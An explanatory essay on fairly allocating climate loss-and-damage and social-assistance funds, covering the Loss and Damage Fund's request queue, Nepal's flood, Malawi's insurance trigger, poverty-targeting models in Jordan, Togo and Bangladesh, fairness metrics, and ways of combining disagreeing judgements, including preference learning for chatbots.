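The fund's limit of $20 million per grant has the same drawback as the cap on Delta. A $20 million grant is about $2,000 per person in Tuvalu and about eight cents per person in Pakistan.

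### 176 requests and $250 million

The fund accepted requests until mid-June 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* that 176 had entered the formal process by the end of that month. They totaled $2.8 billion, eleven times the $250 million in start-up money, and averaged $15.9 million each, so the start-up money would pay for about 16. Sixty-two requests came from the least developed countries. If these were of average size, they would total nearly $1 billion, compared with the $125 million reserved for those countries and small island states together.

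When the board met in Manila in July, the staff had processed four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, for a total of $77.4 million. Approving them would have used almost a third of the start-up money on whichever requests were ready first. The board put them aside. Its member from the Cook Islands warned that limited money and political timelines were pushing the fund towards "first come first serve". Pakistan's member argued that a request filed just before midnight on the last day was as valid as one filed in April.

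How quickly a government applies is a poor measure of its need, because speed depends largely on staff and contacts. The options paper lists 84 national bodies, such as ministries and development banks, that other climate funds have already approved to handle their money. Only 29 of these are in the least developed countries or the islands. A government without such a body has to find an international agency to work with or go through a screening process, so it is likely to apply later.

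The fund's board asked the staff to pick a "starter package" of requests for the next meeting, and allocated another $92 million for it, plus $8 million for fees. Besides meeting the fund's general criteria, the package should test the fund's procedures, show a variety of responses to loss and damage, and try different ways of accessing the money. This suits a pilot phase, whose purpose is to learn. But none of these aims concerns how badly off a country is, so a country with urgent needs may have to wait because its request resembles another's.

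Requests outside the package stay in the queue unless the applicant withdraws them. The fund therefore doesn't have to reject anyone, but even with the extra $100 million it could pay for only about an eighth of what countries have requested. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas, the member from Antigua and Barbuda, disliked choosing a first group before the board had seen the rest. "What we're doing is we're trading off on people's lives," she said. The staff needed more time to review the requests, so the board moved its next meeting from October to 15–18 December 2026, when it is due to consider the package.

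### How much to hold back

Deciding on early claims before seeing later ones is a well-studied problem in logistics. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026) models a truck that leaves a depot with a fixed load and visits a series of sites. The driver knows roughly how much each site might need, but learns the actual amount only on arrival and can't take back what she has delivered. The paper measures success at each site by the fill rate, the share of the site's need that the delivery covers, and unfairness by the gap between the highest and lowest fill rates. First come, first served does badly on this measure of fairness because the early sites get everything they ask for and the last may get nothing.

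The best policy has a fairly simple structure. The driver meets a small request in full and a large one in part, and she chooses the part so that today's fill rate matches the lowest one she expects later. An easier rule of thumb gives similar results if she also visits the sites in a good order:

fill rate = amount left ÷ (this request + expected later requests), up to a maximum of 100%

Suppose the three districts apply to the $10 million fund one after another. Coast asks first, for $4 million, and the government expects Delta to ask for $5 million and Upland for $3 million. The fill rate is 10 ÷ (4 + 8), or 83%, so Coast gets $3.33 million and the government holds back $6.67 million. Delta then asks for $7 million, more than expected. The new fill rate is 6.67 ÷ (7 + 3), or 67%, so Delta gets $4.67 million. Upland asks for $3 million and gets the remaining $2 million, which is also 67%.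 Under first come, first served, Coast would have received its full $4 million, Delta $6 million and Upland nothing. If Coast had asked for only $1.5 million, the government could have paid it in full, because the remaining $8.5 million would have covered the $8 million it expected the other two to request.

Gao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the driver should visit the least predictable sites first and those with known needs last, so that surprises come while she still has enough to adjust. In their simulations, most of the gains in fairness came from the order of the visits, not from how much she gave at each one. A fund can't choose when floods come, but it can follow this advice for some claims. Engineers can estimate the cost of moving a village away from a rising sea years ahead, so the fund can safely set the money aside and decide later.

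They also compared two objectives designed to raise the lowest fill rate, and found that a better score did not always mean a smaller gap between sites. One objective made individual rounds fairer, which suits one-off disaster relief. The other did better on fairness averaged over many rounds, which suits a weekly food bank, where a site that does badly one week can do well the next. A designer who chose the wrong objective could improve its score while worsening the kind of fairness she needs.

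The Loss and Damage Fund couldn't adopt the formula unchanged. Giving all 176 requests the same fill rate would mean about 9% each, or $1.4 million on average, far below the fund's minimum grant of $5 million. The model also assumes that the goods are divisible, and 9% of a sea wall is of little use. Worse, it treats each site's request as its true need, so countries that expected a fill rate of 50% would learn to ask for twice what they need. The fund therefore has to pay some requests more or less in full and turn the others away for now, and it needs a reason for its choice other than the submission date.

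### Nepal and the deleted trigger

On 26 August 2026, a mountainside in the Himalaya collapsed and sent a flood through Nepal and China, killing more than 1,400 people and leaving thousands missing, according to *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026). Nepal's ministers wrote to the UN loss and damage fund five days later. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nepal's floods will test whether loss and damage funds can actually work*, the fund's founding rules allow it to pay immediately after extreme weather, but the board had no fast procedure for doing so. Eight members representing Africa, Asia and the least developed countries called for an extraordinary meeting, which the board held on 22 October, 57 days after the flood.

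The $21.6 million set aside for Nepal includes $1.6 million for administration, and Nepal still has to win approval for a detailed plan, according to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*. By the end of September, Nepal had received about $102 million from other donors at home and abroad. Some board members reportedly insisted that the decision should not set a precedent for other countries' claims, but Manjeet Dhakal, an adviser to the least developed countries, valued it because he thought it did set one.

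Nepal could apply outside the normal window while 176 earlier requests waited. This exception is easy to defend for a disaster on this scale, but the board hasn't said how large a disaster must be to qualify for it. At COP31 the following month, China's delegates asked whether the fund would assess emergency requests the same way as ordinary ones. They wanted a deadline for a fast-payment procedure so that the next disaster wouldn't need another special meeting.

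The first draft of the COP31 decision called on the board to give priority to procedures for fast payment and to "consider indicators and triggers" that could release money after an extreme event. The Arab Group and the Philippines had pushed for explicit guidance of this kind. The EU objected to singling out particular items and called it "micro-managing" the board, according to Hong. The co-chairs removed the passage, citing wide disagreement, despite concerns from the least developed countries and a group of Latin American and Caribbean states. The adopted text refers to the idea only indirectly, by listing the Nepal meeting among the experiences the board should learn from.

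The deletion changed very little legally, since the draft only asked the board to consider triggers. But an actual trigger would bind the fund to pay whenever the event occurred, which is a heavy commitment for a fund that depends on voluntary contributions. A dozen payments of $20 million each would use up nearly all of the $250 million.

Nepal also shows how hard it is to define the event. World Weather Attribution, a research group, found that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that held the mountainside in place. Because the flood began with a collapse, a trigger based on rainfall would probably have missed it. A trigger based on river levels or deaths would have caught it, but somebody would still have had to decide whether it was a climate disaster. Sceptics blamed geology for the collapse and new building along the river for the death toll.

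### When a trigger misses

In 2015 Malawi's government paid almost $5 million for drought insurance with a badly specified trigger. The insurer was African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency. Payment depended on a computer model rather than on measured hunger. The model used satellite estimates of rainfall to calculate how far the maize crop had fallen short of the water it needed, estimated how many people this would affect, and multiplied that number by a cost per person. If the total passed an agreed level, the agency would pay.

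The rains of the 2015–16 season were poor, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of disaster. About 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model estimated that drought had affected roughly 21,000 people, so the estimate triggered no payment.

Investigators later traced the error to the model's assumption that farmers grew a slow-growing type of maize. Many had switched to a faster-growing type, which has to get its water within fewer weeks, so the same dry spell does it more harm. Once the agency corrected the assumption, it agreed to pay $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the declaration, and came to about $1.25 for each person in need.

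Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the gap between what a trigger measures and what people lose, and the problem persists. Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, who ran African Risk Capacity before he became head of the Loss and Damage Fund, told Mersie that losses in Zambia from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, did not trigger a payment despite obvious hardship. He said, "You cannot be too technical when people are actually dying."

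Lowering the trigger reduces the number of misses, but it makes each payment smaller and sends more payments to people who don't need them. Suppose Delta has damaging floods in four of 20 years, and the government has $21 million to pay out over that time. The river passes six metres only in three of those four years. It passes five metres in all four, and also in three years without serious damage. With the trigger at six metres, the government misses one flood and can pay $7 million each time, or $17.50 per person. At five metres it misses none, but it can pay only $3 million each time, or $7.50 per person, and three of the seven payments go to people who didn't need them.

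Better flood data would narrow the choice but not remove it. A fallback would help more. If local officials report serious harm and the trigger hasn't released any money, a survey team could go out within a fixed time, say 30 days, and the fund could pay based on its findings. Malawi's government had to argue for its payment after the fact. A survey would cost little compared with the disasters it would identify, and the fund can reserve money for those disasters as it would for other late claims.

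## Using machine learning to estimate need and damage

A survey team can check the harm from one flood, but some governments have never surveyed most of their people, so they have no scores on which to base payments. Togo had this problem when covid-19 arrived in 2020. Its latest census, from 2011, had no data on household wealth, and its newer surveys had covered only a small fraction of households.

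A model can extend the results of a small survey to everyone else. Researchers interview a few thousand households and gather data that exist for the whole country, such as satellite images or phone records. They train a model to predict the survey result from those data, then apply it to the people and places the survey did not cover. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes this as the usual method.

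The survey result that a model is trained to predict is called the label. The label is a proxy for need, so the choice of label determines whether need means, for example, low consumption or losses in the last flood. An accuracy test can't show which label is right, because it only compares predictions with the chosen label.

### Proxy means tests

Proxy means tests work the same way. Interviewers first question a sample of households at length about their consumption, meaning the value of everything they eat, buy and use. Consumption is easier to measure than income where many people grow their own food. The interviewers also record facts that an official could check in minutes. A statistician then fits a formula that predicts consumption from these facts, and officials collect only these facts from everyone else. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*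 (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) used a consumption survey of this kind from Togo, with interviews that took about three hours and covered more than 200 items.

Suppose the formula starts at $3.00 per person per day, adds $0.80 for a fridge and subtracts $0.25 for each child. A family with a fridge and four children scores $2.80, and a family with no fridge and two children scores $2.50. If families scoring below $2.60 qualify, only the second family does. If the first family's only earner lost her job last week, it still scores $2.80, because the formula counts only the fridge and the children.

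These formulas miss a lot of people. The Togo researchers built one that explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error (the share of poor people missed) below 44%. That is a bad record, but exclusion error depends partly on how many people a scheme can afford to pay. A lottery that pays 29% of the population misses 71% of the poor on average, so a scheme's exclusion error means little until it is compared with that of a lottery paying the same number of people.

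### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's main cash programme, the Unified Cash Transfer (formerly Takaful), ranks applicants with a proxy means test. The National Aid Fund first removes households that fail basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head. A formula with 57 indicators then ranks the rest by estimated poverty, and the fund pays those ranked poorest between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

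Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) criticised this system based on 70 interviews, about half of them with people who had applied. Owning a car lowers a family's chances of receiving aid, even if the family uses it to fetch water and often can't afford the diesel. High electricity and water use can also count against a household. Some applicants told Human Rights Watch that the online form would not accept expenses above their income, so a man who earned 250 dinars a month and spent more had to understate his expenses. The programme is meant for people who can't make ends meet, so a form like this removes some of the best evidence of need.

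The most serious complaint is about family size. The formula counts only Jordanian household members, and unlike Jordanian men, Jordanian women married to foreigners can't pass their citizenship to their children. A woman with a foreign husband and four children can therefore count as a household of one. Better statistics wouldn't help her, because the formula correctly applies a rule that excludes her husband and children.

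The fund replied that no single indicator excludes anyone, but confirmed that it automatically rejects applicants who have a business valued at 3,000 dinars or a car under five years old. It said it let declared expenses exceed income by about 20%, and had set the limit because many applicants reported high expenses and no income. It refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were internal and "constantly changing". The World Bank, which finances the programme, called it one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty schemes, and said it expected to publish an evaluation of the formula in July 2023.

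Seventy interviews can't show how often the formula goes wrong. The fund could have shown this, and Human Rights Watch asked for the error rates. The group's main proposal was to stop ranking families and pay benefits to everyone in certain categories, such as children and the elderly. It cited an estimate that a modest package would cost just under 1% of GDP in its first year and slightly above 2% by 2035. Paying by category would end most disputes about cars and water bills, but many families who aren't poor would also receive money.

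Jordan has kept the formula and expanded the programme. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) praises the national registry behind the ranking and reports a government plan to use it for five more services, including health insurance. The cash programme grew from about 120,000 households in 2022 to 198,868 in 2025, according to Zawya. In September 2026 the monthly benefit was still 40 to 136 dinars, according to Saraya News' *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر*.

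In November 2026 the fund's director told a parliamentary committee that the formula still had 57 indicators, according to Khaberni's *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية* (2026), a report in Arabic. She said that the waiting list never exceeds 2,000 households and that applicants can object online to any item in their file. Field visits confirm that about a third of the households visited qualify. In April the fund also started a separate programme for households with elderly, disabled or chronically ill members, a small step towards paying by category. The waiting list leaves out poor families that never applied and those that the formula ranked as better off than they are.

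### Novissi in Togo

Togo had no registry like Jordan's and no time to build one. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme. People registered by dialling in from a basic mobile phone and received about $10 every two weeks as mobile money. At first the government paid about 510,000 informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the occupations in their voter registrations. Later that year it wanted to reach the rural poor with help from the charity GiveDirectly, but it had money for only 29% of the people in the eligible areas.

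The researchers started with a wealth map that other scientists had made by training a model on satellite images. The map had a wealth estimate for each 2.4-kilometre square of land. The researchers averaged these estimates within each of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, giving more weight to squares with more people. The government then limited the programme to the 100 poorest cantons.

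The second step was to rank people inside those cantons. In September 2020 interviewers questioned 8,915 phone users for about 40 minutes each. The researchers matched each person's answers to their phone records and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. They then used the model to score subscribers, and the programme paid the registered people with the lowest predicted wealth.

A 40-minute phone call is too short to measure consumption, so the interviewers asked about assets and family members instead. The researchers turned the answers into a proxy means score and used it as the label. The phone model was therefore predicting the output of another formula, which explained only about half of the variation in consumption.

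Aiken and colleagues compared the model with other ways of choosing the same number of people. They also simulated a nationwide programme with the older survey, which did measure consumption. The table gives each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that it would miss.

| Method | Rural programme | Nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
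| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

In Togo's rural programme, the phone model did better than any other feasible option, and the original rule did worse than a lottery. The model reduced exclusion errors by 13% compared with paying whole prefectures and by 21% compared with paying whole cantons. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, gives the range for the rural programme as 4% to 21%, but the 4% comes from the nationwide simulation. In that simulation, paying farm workers would have worked slightly better than the phone model. A proxy means test would have worked much better than both, but it needed a registry that Togo didn't have.

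Even the best feasible method missed more than half of the poorest people. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) argues that planners should choose a programme's size as well as the quality of its predictions, because paying more people can do more good than choosing recipients more accurately. In Novissi, paying a random half of the people in the 100 cantons would have reached 50% of the poorest, slightly more than the 47% the model found, but on the same budget each payment would have been 42% smaller. Which is better depends on how much more a family gains from a larger payment, and a prediction model can't determine that.

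The 53% also excludes people who were never ranked. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone before the pandemic, but only 33% of women did. Roughly 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the poorest people tried and succeeded at the same rates, and the model then found 47% of those who registered, the programme would have paid about 14% of the poorest.

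Aiken and colleagues audited the model for fairness and found that it was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. The audit used households whose phone numbers matched the operators' records, so it provides no evidence about women who had no phone. Among the households it covered, paying whole regions treated some groups more unequally than the phone model did.

The predictions also go out of date. With data or a model about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were among the poorest fell by 10% to 14%, which cancelled nearly all of the advantage over paying whole regions. A government that reuses an old model in a new crisis might therefore do no better than if it paid whole regions. Accuracy also varied by region, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

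### Algorithms, surveys and neighbours

The comparison in Togo left out another common method, asking villagers who is poor. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, tested this method in southern Bangladesh, in a programme that gave 22,000 households about $300 each. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households, then checked what share of the poorest 21% each method would find. A proxy means test would have found 52%, a model using phone data 32%, and meetings of 12 to 25 villagers 26%, compared with 21% for a lottery.

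The best survey method found over 50% more of the intended recipients than the phone method did, and even a ten-question scorecard found 42% of them. GiveDirectly, which ran the programme, overstated the result when it wrote that the phone method "matched survey-based methods".

The proxy means test cost more, however, because someone had to visit every household. Screening would have taken about $178,000 of the $5 million budget, compared with $47,000 for the phone model, so each selected family would have received $229 instead of $236. The extra $7 didn't make up for the phone model's worse choice of families. In Togo the phone model did slightly better, because visits cost more there, the programme screened twice as many households on the same budget, and the phone model was more accurate. The Togo data also left out households without a matching phone number, which makes the phone method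 look better than it is.

The choice between phone data and a proxy means test depends mostly on the budget per household screened. At a typical cost of $4 per household visit, the phone model is the better choice when that budget is below $15 on the Bangladesh figures, or $51 on the Togo figures. Of 95 countries, 66 spend more than $51 on cash assistance and should use proxy means tests. Ten spend less than $15 and should use phone data. For the other 19, the better method depends on whether they more closely resemble Bangladesh or Togo. The comparison assumes a single round of payments. A government that uses the same survey for several years spreads its cost, but the accuracy of a proxy means test falls by about 9 percentage points each year as the data age.

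These results also depend on a formula for how much good a dollar does:

value of an extra dollar ∝ 1 ÷ (consumption)³

A dollar therefore counts eight times as much when it goes to a family that consumes half as much as another. With a lower exponent, mistakes about who is poor matter less, so the gaps between methods narrow. With a very high exponent, the more accurate proxy means test is the better method even in Togo. The $15 and $51 figures depend on a judgement about how strongly to favour the poorest, although a finance ministry could read them as technical findings.

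The low score for the village meetings has a similar weakness. The organisers asked villagers to name the households with the lowest "socio-economic status", but the researchers scored the answers against consumption. Villagers were more likely than the phone model or the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers. They may know that a widow with a normal food budget is living on loans, or they may think that widowhood deserves help in itself, but such choices can look like mistakes when judged against consumption.

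In a later survey of 1,100 households, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the village process fair than the phone one. The researchers warn against reading much into this because the two payments differed in size ($9 and $300) and timing, and only the village method came with a meeting to explain it. Still, it's plausible that people accept an outcome more easily when they have seen how their neighbours reached it.

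GiveDirectly says the most vulnerable people, including women, disabled people and the very poorest, are the least likely to own a phone. But in the Bangladesh survey, the 4% of households without phones consumed slightly more than the rest. Both can be true, since household averages don't show when a woman has no phone in a family that does.

### Assessing damage from images

Phone records may identify people who are usually poor, but a flood can suddenly impoverish people who were well off. To find them, Aiken and colleagues suggest changing the training label so that the model looks for people whose consumption has fallen the most. GiveDirectly hopes that a drop in phone credit purchases could signal distress, and that cell tower data could show who is still in a flood zone. But purchases also drop when a tower loses power, and a phone that has stopped moving may have been left behind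 in a damaged house.

Images are a more direct source of information about damage. Analysts commonly label some damaged and undamaged buildings in satellite or aerial images taken after the disaster, and a model trained on those labels classifies the rest. After a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Microsoft researchers did this for the American Red Cross in under two hours per satellite image.

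When checked against damage data collected afterwards, the model had found 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. For every 100 damaged buildings, it missed 20 and flagged 13 undamaged ones. It was far more accurate than any of the poverty models because missing roofs are visible, unlike low incomes.

Tornado damage is easier to see from above, however, because tornadoes tear off roofs. A flood can fill a house with mud and leave the roof intact, so pictures taken after the water has drained may show no damage. An earthquake can crush the ground floor of a building that looks whole from above. These errors affect some people more than others, because people in basements and ground-floor rooms lose the most while the roof above them survives.

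If inspectors visit only the 93 flagged buildings, they'll find all 13 false alarms and none of the 20 misses, and may conclude that the model's only mistake is flagging undamaged buildings. They also need to visit a random sample of the buildings it didn't flag. In a town of 1,000 buildings, about 2% of the 907 unflagged ones would be damaged, so a sample of 200 should include four or five damaged buildings.

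Even with an accurate map of buildings, an aid program still has to identify the people to pay. After Hurricane Helene, GiveDirectly used Propel, an app for checking food stamp balances, to reach people in the areas that Google's tool had picked out. This concentrated the money on people with low incomes, but it left out poor people who didn't receive food stamps or didn't use the app, in a region where the storm had cut power and phone service. An image model can't detect this error, because the people left out live in houses that it classified correctly.

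### A flood model that hides the district

Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, tried to make a damage model fair by design. They used data on Bangladesh's 2022 floods from 87 upazilas (sub-districts) in 11 districts. By the official count, the floods affected 7.2 million people and did $405.5 million of damage. The model's inputs included poverty, housing quality, the depth and duration of the flood, and the number of damaged roads and wells, and its target was economic damage in dollars.

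The authors worried that a model trained on past data would repeat a habit of neglecting remote districts, so they used a method called adversarial debiasing. One part of the model turns the inputs into a compressed summary. A second part predicts damage from the summary, and a third tries to guess which district the summary came from. Training rewards the first part when the damage prediction is right and the guess is wrong:

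total loss = prediction error − λ × error in guessing the district

The number λ sets how much accuracy the designers will give up to hide the district. With λ at 1, the largest gap between any two districts' average predictions fell from $6.54 million to $3.82 million, or 41.6%. The share of the variation in damage that the model explained fell from 81.1% to 78.4%. Ranking areas by a score that gave 60% of the weight to predicted damage and 40% to vulnerability changed the positions of 12 of the 17 test areas, or 70.6%. One poor area in Sunamganj, the worst-hit district, rose from 14th to 6th.

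The large gain in fairness for a small loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because fairness is measured by the parity gap, which is zero only when the model predicts the same average damage for every district. Sunamganj suffered $159.6 million of the $405.5 million in damage, so an accurate model should predict much more damage there than elsewhere. A shrinking gap could mean that the model has stopped underestimating damage in neglected places, or that it has started to understate a real difference between districts.

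In Sunamganj, the average error fell by 30%, which supports the first reading. But it rose by 36% outside the wetland region that includes Sunamganj, an increase the authors describe as intentional. People in those areas may not agree that a worse estimate of their losses is fair.

The data are a more basic problem. The official assessment gives damage by district, and Yesmin and Akter don't explain how they got a figure for each of the 87 areas. They report an average of $8.14 million per area, or $708 million for all 87, but say their total matches the official $405.5 million. The study also has only 17 test areas, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of what it would do for flood victims. And a label in dollars counts a lost brick house for more than a lost mud one, a problem Louisiana's formula shared after Hurricane Katrina.

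### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with accurate data, a fund usually can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Suppose a model selects people for aid in two districts of 1,000 people each, with 500 poor people in the first and 200 in the second. In both districts, 60% of the people it selects are poor, and it misses 40% of the poor. But it also selects 40% of the people who aren't poor in the first district, compared with 10% in the second.

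In both districts, 60% of the people the model selects are poor. The first district has 500 poor people. The model misses 200 of them and selects 500 people in all, of whom 300 are poor and 200 aren't. The other district has 200 poor people. The model selects 200 people there, of whom 120 are poor and 80 aren't.

| | Half are poor | A fifth are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people | 500 | 200 |
| Poor people selected | 300 | 120 |
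| Everyone selected | 500 | 200 |
| Non-poor people selected | 200 | 80 |
| All non-poor people | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-poor people selected | 40% | 10% |

A person who isn't poor is four times as likely to get money by mistake in the first district as in the second. Nobody designed this, and it follows from the head counts. If p is the share of people who are poor, then

share of non-poor selected = p ÷ (1 − p) × (non-poor selected per poor person selected) × (share of the poor reached)

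Consider two districts of 1,000 people, one where half are poor and one where a fifth are. In both, a model selects 60% of poor people for aid, and 60% of the people it selects are poor. In the first district it selects 300 poor people and 200 of the 500 who are not poor, or 40%. In the second it selects 120 poor people and 80 of the 800 who are not poor, or 10%. With the other two measures equal, these error rates can match only if the districts are equally poor or the model never selects a non-poor person. To cut the first district's rate to 10% while still reaching 300 poor people, the model would have to select only 50 non-poor people. Then 86% of the people selected there would be poor, compared with 60% in the second district.

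Parity, the measure in the Bangladesh study, misallocates aid even with a perfect model. If the fund must select the same number of people in each district, say 350, then at least 150 poor people in the first district get nothing and at least 150 people who aren't poor get paid in the second.

A fund therefore has to choose, and for aid there is a good case for equalising exclusion errors across groups first and accepting gaps on the other measures. A poor person whom the model misses may go hungry, whereas a non-poor person who gets money by mistake isn't harmed, though the fund has less for others. The priority would be different for software that accuses people of benefit fraud, because wrongly selecting someone harms them.

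All these measures, however, assume that the label correctly identifies who needs aid. Suppose the model misses 40% of the poor in both Coast and Upland, and selects 10% of everyone else. An auditor who compares exclusion errors between the two will pass it. Now suppose a flood destroyed the homes of 200 of every 1,000 people in Coast, and 50 of those 200 are poor. At these rates, the model selects 30 of the 50 and 15 of the other 150, so it misses 155 of the 200, or 78%. In Upland, only 20 of every 1,000 people lost their homes, and all of them are poor, so the model misses eight, or 40%.

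The model treats the two districts equally if the fund is meant to relieve poverty, but the same payments are badly biased against Coast if the fund is meant to compensate for flood losses. An auditor who has only the poverty label can't detect this bias, so the audit should include at least one measure of need that the designers rejected, preferably chosen by people who disagree with the designers' choice.

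## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Suppose the government of the three districts asks its people what the fund should count, and they split into two equal groups. The flood group gives exposure, poverty and weak services weights of 80, 10 and 10. The hardship group chooses 10, 45 and 45. The two sets of weights produce different scores.

| | Flood group | Hardship group | Average | Lower score |
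|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 81.5 | 34.25 | 57.9 | 34.25 |
| Delta | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Upland | 32 | 74 | 53 | 32 |

The government has several reasonable ways to turn the two groups' views into one decision, and these lead to different places.

### Averages and compromises

If the government averages the two groups' weights, exposure gets 45, the other two get 27.5 each, and Coast comes first. This assumes that a point means the same to both groups, which nobody can check. Coast wins only because the flood group's weights are more uneven, which spreads that group's scores further apart. If the government instead rescales each group's scores so that its favourite district gets 100 and its least favourite gets 0, then averages them, Coast and Upland tie at 50 and Delta gets 49.3.

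Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the hardship group says its weights are 0, 50 and 50, Upland moves into first place with 56. The flood group can reply with 100, 0 and 0, which puts Coast back in first place with 61.25. The government is then averaging two sets of weights that don't reflect what either group believes.

No mixture of the two original weightings puts Delta first. Coast comes first if the flood group has more than about 45% of the influence, and Upland comes first if it has less.

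A government that wants a compromise can compare the lower of each district's two scores and choose the district where it is highest, which is Delta. This rule gives all the influence to whichever group likes the result least. It suits decisions where one group might find the outcome intolerable, but it ignores how many people are in each group. It would still choose Delta if only one person in a hundred belonged to the hardship group.

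### Votes, bargains and minimums

A vote uses only the order in which people rank the districts, so points no longer have to mean the same thing to everyone. If the groups are the same size, every pair of districts ties. If 51 of every 100 people belong to the flood group, Coast wins, even though the other 49 rank it last.

A Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking, giving a district one point for every district ranked below it. With a 51–49 split, Coast gets 102 points, Delta 100 and Upland 98. Suppose the government adds a fourth district, Plain, which scores 15 on exposure, 50 on poverty and 50 on weak services. Delta and Upland are worse off than Plain on every indicator, so both groups rank Plain below them, but the hardship group ranks it above Coast. Delta then wins with 200 points, Upland gets 198, and Coast drops to third with 153, even though nobody has changed their ranking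 of the original three.

The flood group can make Coast win by lying about its preferences. If its members claim to rank Plain second, Delta third and Upland last, Coast wins with 153 points. Plain gets 151, so the whole fund nearly goes to a district that neither group wants.

Bargaining lets the groups split the money. Suppose each group values a dollar according to its own score for the district that gets it. Giving 47% of the fund to Coast and 53% to Upland is then worth 55.3 to each group, slightly more than spending everything on Delta. But the bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the sides choose the deal with the highest product of their gains over that fallback. Under this rule, Coast gets 47% if the fallback is to spend everything on Delta and 61% if it is to spend nothing. If the fallback is an existing plan that gives everything to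 Coast, the flood group has no reason to give any of it up. When the Loss and Damage Fund's board bargained over its 50% minimum, the rich countries had the better fallback because their contributions are voluntary.

The government can also protect each group with a minimum. For example, it might consider only plans worth at least 50 to both groups and choose the one with the highest average. That plan would give about 60% of the money to Coast and 40% to Upland, and would be worth 61.7 to the flood group and 50.2 to the hardship group. The result depends mostly on the level of the minimum. If the government sets it at 60, no plan qualifies, because no plan is worth more than 55.3 to both groups.

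Finally, the government can keep the two views separate. An AI system could draw up one plan for each set of weights and show officials the payments that differ. This works well when the plans largely overlap, since officials can approve the common part and spend their time on the rest. But in a programme with a million households, the disputed part may still be too long for anyone to read.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

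Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1950 that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet four demands:

- It produces a consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

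The Borda count violates the third demand, as Plain's effect on Coast and Delta shows. Majority voting on each pair of districts can violate the first. Suppose a third of voters rank the districts Coast, Delta, Upland; a third rank them Delta, Upland, Coast; and a third rank them Upland, Coast, Delta. Two thirds then prefer Coast to Delta, two thirds prefer Delta to Upland, and two thirds prefer Upland to Coast, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

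Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so people overstate it when they take it to mean, as they sometimes do, that no fair way of combining views exists. Averaging the two groups' scores meets all four demands, because Coast's average doesn't change when Plain joins the list. But averaging assumes that the groups' points are comparable, which is an ethical judgement that the proof neither supports nor refutes.

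The theorem also concerns what a rule does in every possible case, but majority voting works well when people differ along a single line. In the three districts, that line runs from floods to hardship, with Delta in the middle. If 49 voters belong to the flood group, 49 to the hardship group, and two rank Delta first because they think hardships compound, Delta beats each of the others by 51 votes to 49. A government can therefore check how its people actually disagree before worrying about the cases in which its rule would fail.

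### One score for everyone

Developers of AI systems combine people's judgements all the time, often without choosing a rule for it. The usual way to teach a chatbot what people want is to show them pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. A model then learns a score u for each answer, using this formula:

chance of choosing a over b = e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If a's score is 1 higher than b's, the model predicts that people will choose a 73% of the time. A fund could train a model to rank claims in the same way.

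The formula gives each option only one score, so it treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people really differ, and the training data compare every pair of options equally often, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count. Training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted wins match its actual wins, and predicted wins rise with the score, so the option that wins most often across the whole pool gets the highest score.

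Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to American universities. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 of every 100 users find this information a slight nuisance and lose one point each, while the other 20 gain 50 points each because it shows them how to afford a degree. Including the information is worth 9.2 points per user on average. But the training data contain 80 choices against it and 20 for it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

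An aid fund could make the same mistake if it asked claimants to choose between payment by phone and payment in person. Most might slightly prefer the phone, but the minority without phones would get nothing if that option won. Each choice would count once, whether the claimant stood to gain a little convenience or lose the whole payment.

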